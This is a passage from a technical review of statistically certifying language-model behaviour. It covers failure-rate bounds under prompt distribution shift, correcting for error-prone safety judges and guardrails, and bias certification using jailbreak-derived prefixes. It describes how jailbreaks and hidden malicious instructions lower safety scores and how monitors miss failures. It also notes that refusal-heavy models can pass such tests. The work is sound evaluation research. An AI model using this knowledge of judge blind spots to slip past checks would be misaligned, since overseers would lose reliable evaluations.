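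A model's failure rate is less sensitive to how the prompt distribution weights different kinds of prompts when the model performs about equally well on all of them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set correctly and 55.2% of the other, so its weighted average failure rate rises from 12.7% to 41.2% when the harder set goes from 10% to 90% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so the same change raises its failure rate only from 10.6% to 15.4%.

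The tester can avoid choosing w by certifying each kind of prompt separately. For example, 300 ordinary prompts with no failures give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate at 97.5% confidence, and 300 hard prompts with 60 failures give about 25%. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. Anyone can then use them to bound the overall failure rate for their own mixture, which is at most 1.5% if 1% of prompts are hard, 3.6% if 10% are, and 13.1% if 50% are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a similar correction for existing tests, which re-weights the results for each class of conditions by how often that class should occur. Re-weighting cannot correct for a class that the tests left out.

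### When use differs from the certified distribution

If the tester has only one overall bound, it can still give some protection when use changes. Let Δ be the certified distribution, Δ′ the distribution in use, and f(x) the per-prompt failure probability. Suppose no prompt is more than c times likelier in use than in the test, so that Δ′(x) ≤ c · Δ(x) for every x. Then the failure rate in use is

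p′ = Σ Δ′(x) · f(x) ≤ c · Σ Δ(x) · f(x) = c · p.

If c is 4, a certified bound of 0.5% becomes 2% at the same confidence level. The argument requires that the sampler can draw every prompt people actually send. A prompt it can never draw makes the ratio infinite, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) notes about a similar formula for changes in a classifier's accuracy.

The total variation distance (TV) also covers new prompts. It is half the sum of |Δ′(x) − Δ(x)| over all prompts, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since f(x) is never more than 1, moving that share can raise the failure rate by at most the same amount, so p′ ≤ p + TV. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves this bound for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1.

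The table starts from a certified bound of 0.5% for the model above, tested on a distribution in which 1% of prompts are hard. In the last row, 5% of the prompts are in a language that the test left out, and the rest follow the certified distribution.

| Use | c | Bound using c | Total variation | Bound using total variation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% hard | 4 | 2% | 3 points | 3.5% | 0.9% |
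| 50% hard | 50 | 25% | 49 points | 49.5% | 10% |
| 5% in a new language | no limit | none | 5 points | 5.5% | up to 5.3% |

Both bounds are usually pessimistic. Adding the total variation distance covers the worst case, in which every extra prompt fails and every prompt it replaces would have passed. *When to Trust a PFN*, whose version of this bound is looser by a factor of two, reports that real changes in data rarely come close to that case.

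Total variation is least useful for rare failures. If a tester certifies a failure rate of one in a million and 0.01% of use moves to new prompts, the bound rises about a hundredfold. Some other measures of distance can stay close to zero after such a change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs pairs of distributions that are almost identical by Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance, but whose one-in-N worst outcomes are arbitrarily far apart, by moving only 2/N of the probability.

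A tester who uses total variation also has to estimate it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts tasks into a fixed set of categories and compares how often each occurs in testing and in use. Suppose the pharmacy sorts 1,000 logged prompts into 20 categories and knows the test frequencies exactly. The method's inequalities then bound the estimate's error at about 11 percentage points with 95% confidence. Reducing this bound to one point would take around 120,000 logged prompts, and the comparison would still ignore differences within a category, such as wording.

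### Who chooses the weights

In the example with ordinary and hard prompts, whoever chooses the weights can obtain any failure rate between 0.1% and 20%. A company selling a model has a reason to include few hard prompts, and a critic has a reason to include many. The company also holds the logs, which outsiders usually can't see. The organisation that deploys the model often knows its users best, and a regulator may want to set the range of inputs itself. A tester can limit manipulation by publishing the weights before the test and reporting separate failure rates for different kinds of prompt.

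Zhao argues that no single set of weights is correct, because people use the same model for different purposes and disagree about what counts as a failure. In his example, a company accepts a version of its support chatbot only if the upper bound on the rate of serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5% for a named population of customers. On this view, a benchmark's mix of questions is just another set of weights, and a tester has to justify applying it to any particular group of users.

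Software engineers had doubts about measuring operational profiles long before language models. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact profile before release, though similar products and market research can give a rough idea. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe OpenAI's published data on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive available. But they had no operational data for their own experiments and weighted each benchmark by its number of questions, which they say is unsuitable for a real deployment.

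Partial knowledge of the prompt distribution can still be useful. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates each weight from a usage log as a range that narrows as the log grows, and carries this uncertainty into the final claim. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows what a tester can claim about protection systems when the mix of demands in the test differs from the mix in operation. Zhao suggests dating every profile and listing the changes that would require a new one.

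None of these methods reliably describes attackers, who can change their prompts in response to a model's defences. A tester can sample from a collection of known attacks, but the result shows only how often an attack drawn at random from that collection works. If the rate is 1% and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

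## Deciding whether a response counts as a failure

A certificate can mislead even when the prompt distribution matches real use, because the checker may mark responses wrongly. The certificate bounds how often the checker flags a response, which equals the true failure rate only if the checker is always right or its mistakes cancel out. The pharmacy's checker, for example, misses "two tablets" but flags a reply that the shop sells vitamin C in 500 mg tablets, which isn't a dose of a prescription medicine.

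### Kinds of checker

| Checker | How it decides | Cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Searches the response for fixed text or patterns | Almost nothing | Misses wording its author didn't foresee; flags the same words in harmless replies |
| Static analysis | Scans program code for known dangerous patterns without running it | Low | Misses flaws outside its rules; flags code that is safe in context |
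| Trained classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled examples | Low, after labelling and training | Unreliable on content unlike its training examples |
| Language model as judge | Follows written instructions | One model call per response | Varies with the model and the wording of the instructions |
| Human rater | Reads the response | Highest | Raters disagree on borderline cases |

Researchers measure a checker's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The comparison gives b, the share of true failures that the checker misses, and a, the share of good responses that it falsely flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran a trained classifier and three small language models on 596 responses to harmful requests, using the majority vote of three people as the correct label. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process speech,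 compared a language model judge with people on 500 responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) did the same on 270.

| Checker | Failures missed (b) | Good responses flagged (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Gao) | 2.6% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge (Gao) | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge (Gao) | 83% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge (Gao) | 94% | 0.6% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 14% |
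| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 13% | 13% |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones because papers define error rates differently. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a miss rate of 9.6%, which is the 26 missed failures divided by all 270 responses. The published precision (the share of flagged responses that are true failures) implies about 195 true failures in total, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

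Gao's comparison favours the classifier, because the 596 responses come from the data set its developers used to validate it. The three judges are also small models with untuned instructions, so larger models may do much better. Classifiers can vary widely too. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) tested four off-the-shelf classifiers on documents with hidden malicious instructions, and the classifiers missed between 13% and 94% of the attacks. In another of their tests, a judge missed 52% of privacy leaks with a short hand-written instruction, but 12–13% after automatic tools rewrote the instruction.

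A judge can also fail to give a verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, one judge's built-in safety filter blocked a disproportionate number of the responses that violated human rights. Dropping these responses removes failures from the sample. Counting every missing verdict as a failure keeps the upper bound on the failure rate valid.

### Correcting the bound for the checker's mistakes

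Suppose the true failure rate is p. The checker flags a share 1 − b of the failures and a share a of the good responses, so the rate at which it flags responses is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. The estimator requires a + b to be below 1, which means the checker must flag a larger share of failures than of good responses.

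False flags matter most when failures are rare. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 20 models gave 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. Automated judges flagged 352 of them (24.5%), about 7.8 times as many as people considered harmful. The judges missed 42.2% of the harmful responses and falsely flagged 23.4% of the others. Applying the formula to these numbers gives a true rate of about 3.3%, close to the 3.1% implied by the human labels.

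Missed failures, by contrast, make the model look safer than it is. If the judge flags none of the responses to 299 sampled prompts, the 95% upper bound on q is 1%. If the judge never flags a good response but misses 30% of failures, the bound on the true failure rate is 1% / 0.7, or about 1.43%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 427 unflagged responses. With Gao's Qwen2.5-7B judge, which missed 83% of failures, the bound from 299 unflagged responses would be 5.7%.

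A tester who doesn't know the false-flag rate a can set it to zero. Since q is always at least p(1 − b), dividing the upper bound on q by 1 − b gives a valid upper bound on p for any a, though it will be too high if the checker flags many good responses.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for checkers that flag too much, which is to multiply the flagged rate by the checker's precision. But precision depends on how common failures are. About 45% of the responses in Gao's data were harmful, and the classifier's precision was 83.5%. If only 1% were harmful, the same classifier would flag about 16.8% of responses, and only one flag in 17 would be right. Multiplying 16.8% by 83.5% gives 14%, fourteen times the true rate.

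### Estimating the checker's mistakes from human labels

A tester can estimate a and b by having people label a small sample of responses and comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. These estimates are uncertain too, and a certificate that ignores this will claim too much. Lee and colleagues add up the three sources of uncertainty. In the notation above, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

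[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² · b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − b)²,

where n is the number of responses that only the judge marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad responses in the human-labelled sample. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. The denominator makes a poor judge expensive. With a = 10% and b = 40%, for example, it multiplies the variance by four. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately for this reason.

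Lee and colleagues' interval relies on a normal approximation, which is least reliable for rare failures. A stricter method splits the 5% chance of error between two Clopper–Pearson bounds, one on b and one on q. If the judge misses 15 of 50 known failures, b is at most 44.6% with 97.5% confidence. Given the 299 clean results, q is at most 1.23% with the same confidence. The true failure rate is then at most 1.23% / 0.554, or 2.2%, with 95% confidence. If the judge instead misses 150 of 500 known failures, the bound is 1.9%.

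It is hard to find enough failures to label when the model rarely fails. A random sample of 1,000 responses from a model that fails 1% of the time contains about ten failures. If the judge misses three of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate b runs from 7% to 65%. Testers can collect failures elsewhere, for example from a weaker model, because the formula treats failures and good responses separately. The formula then assumes that the judge spots those failures as reliably as it spots the tested model's. A weaker model's failures may be blatant, whereas the 26 failures that the judge missed in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* involved subtle harm.

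The same assumption matters whenever a few labels are used to correct many verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs of items to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates among its limitations. It accounts for the uncertainty by drawing new values of a and b 10,000 times and recalculating the corrected rate each time.

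In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned the correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They describe the test's error control as strict, but their theorem allows the chance of wrongly certifying a model to exceed the stated level by an amount that shrinks as the sample sizes grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for that case.

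Their analysis also shows when a judge is worth using. Suppose the limit is 2%, the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 95% of failures. Adding the judge to the human labels makes the test more likely to certify the model if the judge falsely flags 0.5% of good responses, but less likely if it falsely flags 5%.

### Guarantees for the checker itself

Some researchers have tried to certify the judge directly. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the total error rate of a judge that someone has fine-tuned on labelled examples. Its error rate on those examples is too optimistic, since training fitted the judge to them. PAC-Bayes theory allows for this by adding a penalty for the complexity of what the judge learned, which Lamb and colleagues measure as the number of bits needed to write down the change that training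 made to the model. If the judge is wrong on a share ê of its n training examples, the bound is the largest true error rate e that satisfies

kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ [ L · ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05) ] / n,

where L is the length of the description in bits and kl(x ‖ y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The bound holds with 95% confidence.

For one judge with 8 billion parameters, Lamb and colleagues compressed the learned change to 80 bits, or 91 including the code for its length. If such a judge were wrong on 18% of 792 training examples, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 37%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, produced changes of 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest data set, and its bound was always 100%. The compressed judges had bounds of 36–40% on the data set of 792 examples, where their error rates on separate test data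 were 14–20%. On the data set of about 300,000 examples, their bounds were 17–23% and their test error rates were 16–21%.

The guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same prompts and model that the judge will monitor, and that every response has one correct label. If the model, its settings or the prompts change, the guarantee must be recalculated. An ordinary bound computed from labelled examples that the judge never trained on is often better. On the two smaller data sets, this bound became tighter than the guarantee once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the examples.

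A bound on the judge's total error also barely constrains b when failures are rare, since a judge that passes everything misses every failure but is wrong only as often as the model fails. The flagged rate q and the true failure rate can differ by at most the judge's total error rate. If the bound on q is 1% and the bound on the judge's error is 17%, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%.

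Jawad and colleagues bound b itself. They study guardrails, which are judges that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and look for an instruction that misses few attacks while letting harmless content through. Their simpler procedure, CPS, works as follows:

1. An automatic tool writes 20 candidate instructions using training examples.
2. The judge applies each candidate to a separate set of labelled attacks and harmless examples.
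3. A Clopper–Pearson bound on the missed share is computed for each candidate at an error probability of 0.5%, so that all 20 bounds hold together with 90% confidence.
4. CPS keeps the candidates whose bound is below the target and chooses the one that passes the most harmless examples.

CPS returns nothing if no candidate qualifies. With 149 attacks and a target of 10%, a candidate can miss at most five. A second procedure, CRISP, keeps rewriting the instruction based on the results. Reusing the same test set would normally invalidate the bounds, so CRISP gets only limited information from it and stops when an error budget runs out.

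In 12 experiments on attacks hidden in text, CPS found a certified instruction in eight and CRISP in all 12. Every certified instruction met its target on new test data, but stricter targets blocked more harmless content. Using CRISP's instruction for a 10% target, GPT-4o-mini passed 58% of the harmless documents in one data set, compared with 86% for a 30% target. Jawad and colleagues also repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of that data set. All 49 instructions certified at 20% and all 50 certified at 30% met their targets.

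These guarantees require a judge that always gives the same answer to the same input, and attacks drawn independently from the distribution that occurs in actual use. They don't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail. Under these assumptions, if the judge is certified to miss at most 30% of failures, 299 clean results would justify the 1.43% bound with at least 85% confidence overall.

### Refusals that count as passes

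A pharmacy chatbot that answers every question with "I can't help with that" never states a dose, so it would get the best possible certificate despite being useless. Prompt Guard, one of the guardrail classifiers that Jawad and colleagues tested, has the same problem. On one data set, it missed only 7% of attacks but let through only 14% of harmless messages.

The pharmacy can guard against this with a second certificate. It would sample questions the chatbot should answer, such as whether a medicine is in stock, and count each refusal as a failure. Some tests already count refusals as failures because only one answer is correct. In the driving example, Qwen2-VL failed when it declined to turn in the rain.

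Checkers also misjudge responses that contain refusals. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false flags were responses that refused and then added harmless text, such as an explanation of the danger. A checker that only searches for refusal phrases can pass a reply that begins with "I'm sorry" and then gives the harmful instructions. It can also flag a reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing harmful. Gao cites earlier work that found many such replies among apparently successful attacks.

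### Failures with no agreed definition

The correction formula assumes that every response is either a failure or not, and that people can tell which. This is usually true for a wrong date or a leaked email address, but harm and bias are harder to define. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69.

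When a language model judge and human raters disagree, the judge may not be wrong. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five language models with that of three people on 500 responses, and the two disagreed about harm in 39 cases. The paper classified 24 of these as borderline in severity, ten as dependent on cultural context, and only five as clear errors by the models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An overall agreement rate, such as the 76% between LLMCert-B's bias detector and human raters, doesn't show how many of the disagreements are errors or whether they overstate or understate failures.

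A tester can show how much the definition of failure matters by computing the bound under more than one rule. Suppose three raters read 300 responses. All three call the same three responses failures, and only one or two raters call another nine failures. Counting only the unanimous failures gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the failure rate, while counting every response that any rater called a failure gives 6.4%. Feng and colleagues point out that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

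## Certifying bias across demographic groups

One response is rarely enough to show that a model is biased. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to describe a female plumber's working day, and the reply dwells on her mistakes. This is evidence of bias only if the same request about a male plumber gets a kinder reply. LLMCert-B therefore gives its checker one response for each group, and the checker returns a single verdict on the whole set. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a relational property, a term from program verification for a requirement that links a program's behaviour on several inputs.

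### Counterfactual prompt sets

Chaudhary and colleagues split each prompt into the words that name a demographic group and everything else. They call a set of prompts counterfactual if it meets three conditions:

- Everything except the group is identical in every prompt.
- The set names more than one group.
- An unbiased model would answer each prompt as if it mentioned no group.

The third condition excludes requests where the group ought to affect the answer. For example, a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent may deserve different answers for different people. Because the sampler can't identify these requests, whoever builds the set has to judge which ones to exclude.

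The definition adapts counterfactual fairness, an older standard for classifiers that compares the predictions for one person under different values of a protected attribute such as race. Text is harder to compare than predictions because two equally fair replies will almost never have the same wording. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives a more precise version for text, which extracts the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone from a response and requires each to be equally likely whichever group the prompt names.

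### The certified quantity and the three kinds of prefix

Each certificate covers one fixed counterfactual set, Q₁ to Qₛ. The sampler draws a random prefix r, puts it before every prompt in the set, and sends each prompt to the model separately. The general formula for bias certificates then becomes

C = Pr over r ∼ Δ_pre of [ D(L(r + Q₁), …, L(r + Qₛ)) = 0 ],

where Δ_pre is the distribution of prefixes, and L and D are the model and the checker, as before. All the prompts in a draw share one prefix, so they still differ only in the group.

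Chaudhary and colleagues used three prefix distributions. The first produces random tokens. The second combines known jailbreaks, which are instructions written to make a model ignore its safety training, and makes small random changes to them. The third takes one known jailbreak and adds random noise to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Adding this noise requires access to the model's internals, so they used the third distribution only on open models.

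The random-token distribution can produce any sequence of the chosen length, including undiscovered jailbreaks. But each one has a tiny probability, so a certificate based on 50 draws gives almost no information about them. For the other two distributions, Chaudhary and colleagues added words to the jailbreak that encourage biased answers. Those certificates therefore measure how often a model gives unbiased answers when prompted to be biased, which can differ greatly from how often it gives biased answers to ordinary users.

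### The experiment

Chaudhary and colleagues took their prompts from two public data sets. They randomly chose 250 unfinished sentences about professions from BOLD and asked each model to complete every sentence once for a man and once for a woman. They also tested all 48 stereotypes in DecodingTrust, naming black people in one prompt and white people in the other.

Each certificate used 50 draws and a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, and took one or two minutes to produce for most models. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024. The five open models were tested with three prefix distributions and the four closed ones with two, for a total of 6,854 certificates and about 685,000 responses.

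Chaudhary and colleagues simulated the confidence interval 1,000 times at each of 11 success rates. At every rate, the interval contained the true value more than 95% of the time, as the method guarantees.

### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

The table gives the BOLD results as percentages of unbiased response pairs. The first two result columns are ordinary benchmark scores from running each item five times, with no prefix or with the unmodified jailbreak. The other columns give lower and upper bounds averaged over the 250 certificates. As with the privacy certificates, the 95% confidence doesn't apply to these averages.

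| Model | No prefix | Known jailbreak | Random tokens | Jailbreak mixture | Embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9 | 89.4 | 93–100 | 90–99 | 73–89 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.7 | 99.8 | 93–100 | 93–100 | 92–100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 92–100 | 92–100 | 93–100 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 93–100 | 91–100 | 93–100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 41.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 | 30–52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 74.1 | 92–100 | 60–83 | – |
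| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 50.2 | 92–100 | 44–67 | – |
| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 92–100 | 80–96 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 99.8 | 93–100 | 92–100 | – |

Random tokens had almost no effect on BOLD, given that the best possible result from 50 draws is 93–100%. GPT-4's results are the strongest evidence for sampling around a known attack. It scored 99.9% with the unmodified jailbreak, which would have suggested that it was immune, but its average bounds under the mixture were 80–96%. Chaudhary and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety filters, so its results apply only to the model without them.

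DecodingTrust gave a different pattern. These are the five models whose average lower bound fell below 80% for at least one distribution:

| Model | No prefix | Known jailbreak | Random tokens | Jailbreak mixture | Embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88.7 | 76.2 | 71–92 | 92–100 | 51–78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.5 | 100.0 | 79–96 | 92–100 | 92–100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 72.9 | 91–100 | 85–99 | 46–73 |
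| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.6 | 94.6 | 92–100 | 73–93 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6 | 56.7 | 93–100 | 66–88 | – |

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude from Vicuna-13B's result for random tokens that gibberish can make a model biased. But the model scored 88.7% with no prefix, which is within the 71–92% range, so the gibberish may have had no effect. Llama-2-7B's results are better evidence that gibberish can cause bias, because its score without a prefix is above its average upper bound.

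They also found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its bias, and suggest that the quality of safety training may matter more. They compared only two pairs of models, the smaller and larger versions of Vicuna and Llama.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions describe average behaviour, because they aren't designed to find the worst prefix. Mistral-7B's average lower bound on DecodingTrust was 85% under the mixture, but the unmodified jailbreak reduced its score to 72.9%. Random changes often weaken a jailbreak, and an attacker would use the original.

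### From verdicts to bounds

The first version of the work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, May 2024), called the tool QuaCer-B and gave verdicts instead of bounds. The tester chose a tolerable rate of bias, and the program drew prefixes until the whole interval lay above or below that rate, or until it reached a maximum number of draws. It labeled the model biased on that item if the interval lay above the rate, unbiased if it lay below, and undecided if the draws ran out first.

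For GPT-4 under the jailbreak mixture on BOLD, the verdict was "biased" on 46 of the 250 items, "unbiased" on 94 and "undecided" on 110. An average of 80–96% can hide such variation between items. However, the counts depend on the chosen tolerance, and the many undecided items suggest that GPT-4's rate was often too close to that tolerance to reach a verdict within the number of draws allowed.

The stopping rule also weakened the guarantee, because Clopper–Pearson needs a fixed number of draws. By October 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues had replaced the verdicts with bounds from a fixed 50 draws, which removed this problem.

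### What the two detectors count as bias

For BOLD, a trained classifier compares how favourably the two texts portray their subjects and flags the pair if the difference is above a threshold. It also flags the pair if either text alone scores above the threshold, to catch replies that insult both groups. For DecodingTrust, a simple program searches for phrases such as "I agree" and "I disagree". It flags a set if the model agrees with the stereotype for some groups but not all.

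A model therefore passes the DecodingTrust test if it agrees with the stereotype about everyone or refuses to answer. Llama and Claude often passed by refusing, as did GPT-4 on DecodingTrust, and Chaudhary and colleagues say they would have preferred neutral, helpful answers. The phrase search may also explain why Vicuna-13B looks less biased in the table with the jailbreak mixture (92–100%) than with no prefix (88.7%), since the jailbreak may have made it reply in words the program doesn't recognise.

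Chaudhary and colleagues compared the BOLD detector with human judgement on 490 pairs of responses, using the majority vote of three crowd workers for each pair. The detector agreed with the workers on 76% of pairs. The workers saw bias in 93% of the pairs it flagged, but it flagged only 50% of the pairs they considered biased. These figures imply that the workers found bias in about 45% of all pairs and that the detector falsely flagged about 3% of the rest.

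Because the detector misses so much, Chaudhary and colleagues believe their bounds make the models look fairer than they are. If it missed half of all failures, 50 unflagged draws would support a failure rate of at most about 14% instead of 7%. But the same correction can't apply to every model. A detector that caught only half of Mistral-7B's failures would flag at most 50% of its response pairs, while Mistral's average bounds under the mixture put the flagged share between 58% and 78%. The detector must have caught more than half of Mistral's failures, perhaps because they were blatant. A corrected certificate would need a separate human check of the detector for each model and prefix distribution.

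Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the detector's errors partly average out because each certificate combines many draws. Combining draws reduces the effect of random errors, but even 50,000 draws would not correct a consistent tendency to miss subtle bias. The researchers also disagreed with some of the workers' verdicts. After reading the pairs that only the detector had flagged, they judged those pairs to be biased.

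The certificates don't record which group the bias harms. For one sentence about software and automation, the flagged replies from Mistral and Gemini disparaged women, while GPT-4's disparaged men. The detector counts both as failures. To find out who is harmed, one has to read the sampled responses or compute a separate certificate for each direction.

### Chance differences between responses

A checker that compares single responses can also mistake randomness for bias. Suppose a model agrees with a stereotype with probability g, whichever race the prompt names. It ignores race completely, but the DecodingTrust detector will flag it whenever it happens to agree for one group and not the other. For two groups, the probability of this is

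2g(1 − g),

which is 18% if g is 10% and 50% if g is one half. With three groups it rises to 3g(1 − g), exactly one and a half times as much.

When Chaudhary and colleagues added Asian people to the DecodingTrust prompts for Mistral-7B, the average bounds on the unbiased share under embedding noise fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. Going by the midpoints, the share flagged as biased rose from about 40% to 67%. Adding a third group would have raised it to about 60% even for a model that ignored race, so most of the increase may be due to chance. Chaudhary and colleagues recognise that the detector is skewed towards finding bias when there are more than two groups, but the two-group figure also includes chance differences.

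*Compared to What?* (2026) makes a related criticism of older bias benchmarks, which implicitly treat every difference between two responses as an effect of the demographic attribute. A tester can measure the effect of chance by sending each prompt twice and counting how often the detector flags the pair of replies. If it flags 15% of pairs from identical prompts and 18% of pairs from prompts that differ by race, race explains little of the 18%. Some researchers instead use the same random numbers to generate both responses, so any difference must come from the change in prompt.

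*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) changes the definition to allow for randomness. It samples a set of responses for each demographic group and requires the expected difference between the two sets to stay below a tolerance. This takes many more responses per prompt, but a model whose responses don't depend on race would no longer fail because two sampled responses happened to differ.

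### Later work on certifying bias

No one appears to have published a replication of LLMCert-B on newer models, so its results are weak evidence about current systems. Later researchers have mostly studied other definitions of bias, or whether counterfactual prompts measure bias properly.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) covers models that make yes-or-no decisions. It uses demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives a particular decision to each group. The auditor calls the model fair if the estimated gap between groups is within a tolerance chosen by whoever commissions the audit.

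A rule that passes a model when its estimated gap in acceptance rates is within a tolerance doesn't certify the model, because a certificate requires a bound on the true gap. A model whose true gap is exactly at the tolerance will pass about half the time. Suppose a model accepts 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. The estimated gap is 5 points, so the model passes. But the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 13 points, so the audit hasn't established that the gap is within the tolerance. Demographic parity can also miss bias that counterfactual pairs reveal, because unfair decisions against women in one occupation can cancel unfair decisions against men in another.

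*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents BAFA, a tool that audits group fairness in closed models with as few queries as possible. The paper calls its uncertainty bounds "a kind of certificate", but only for the chosen fairness measure, prompt distribution and moment in time. It also warns that a model can satisfy the measure and still cause substantial harm.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee. It defines bias as a change in a language model judge's scores when something irrelevant in the context changes. The method adds random noise to the scores and bounds how far such changes can shift the result. The guarantee covers one fixed batch of judgements and the kind of change tested, and the paper stresses that it doesn't extend to unseen contexts. LLMCert-B's certificates do extend to unseen prefixes, but each covers only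 one fixed set of prompts.

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* examines tests that state a person's group outright. It found that these tests consistently make models appear to classify text associated with White people as negative at disproportionately high rates, a distortion it attributes to the templates. LLMCert-B also names groups directly, so its racial results may contain a similar distortion, although the models it tests complete or judge sentences instead of classifying text.

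More natural prompts may differ in more than the demographic group, which breaks the first condition for a counterfactual set. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) tests software that screens job applicants. A language model writes a neutral CV, and in a separate step adds details that indicate a demographic group. The paper warns that this second step could introduce stereotyped or unrealistic framing, so a lower score for one CV might have nothing to do with bias. The paper suggests having people review a sample of the CVs or comparing them with CVs written by people.

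## Certifying correct answers to questions about a text

A checker can grade a factual answer from a single response if the tester already knows the correct answer. The Illinois group gets correct answers by generating its questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as labelled links between entities such as people, places and drugs. Each prompt also includes text that should contain the answer, so the certificates bound how often a model answers correctly when the prompt supplies the facts.

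*QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) tested five small models and used another language model to grade their free-text answers. A rewritten version from April 2025 added medical questions, larger models and multiple-choice answers. Most of the numbers below come from that version. Chaudhary and colleagues published the final version at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

### From a path to a question

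The general questions come from Wikidata5m, a graph of about five million nodes. Each node has the opening text of a Wikipedia page and a list of alternative names. The sampler starts at a chosen node, picks a random path length, and follows edges until the path is that long. One example path starts at Chandler Bing, a television character, and follows the "actor" edge to Matthew Perry and the "birth date" edge to 19 August 1969. The model receives this question as "Chandler Bing→(actor)→(birth date)→?", a form few users would type, and has to combine two facts to answer it.

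Each certificate covers the paths from one starting node. Chaudhary and colleagues certified 50 starting nodes, all from densely connected parts of the graph, so the results provide little evidence about obscure subjects. They estimate that each starting node yields an average of about 3 × 10^15 different questions, mostly because every node and edge on a path can appear under several names.

These random synonyms appear in every certified prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues compare two settings. In the plain setting, the supporting passages are in a fixed order and leave out sentences likely to cause confusion. In the distractor setting, the order is random and the prompt also includes distractors, which are passages about entities that are not on the path but have the right kind of relation to something on it. Because the distractor setting makes both changes at once, the results don't separate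 the effect of shuffling from that of distractors.

### A medical question from graph to mark

The medical questions come from PrimeKG, a graph covering about 17,000 diseases and four million relations. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote nine question patterns, such as finding a drug that targets a gene linked to a disease, and each pattern defines a certificate. The following example uses a pattern that Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote as a Lumos program, though the drugs are chosen here for illustration:

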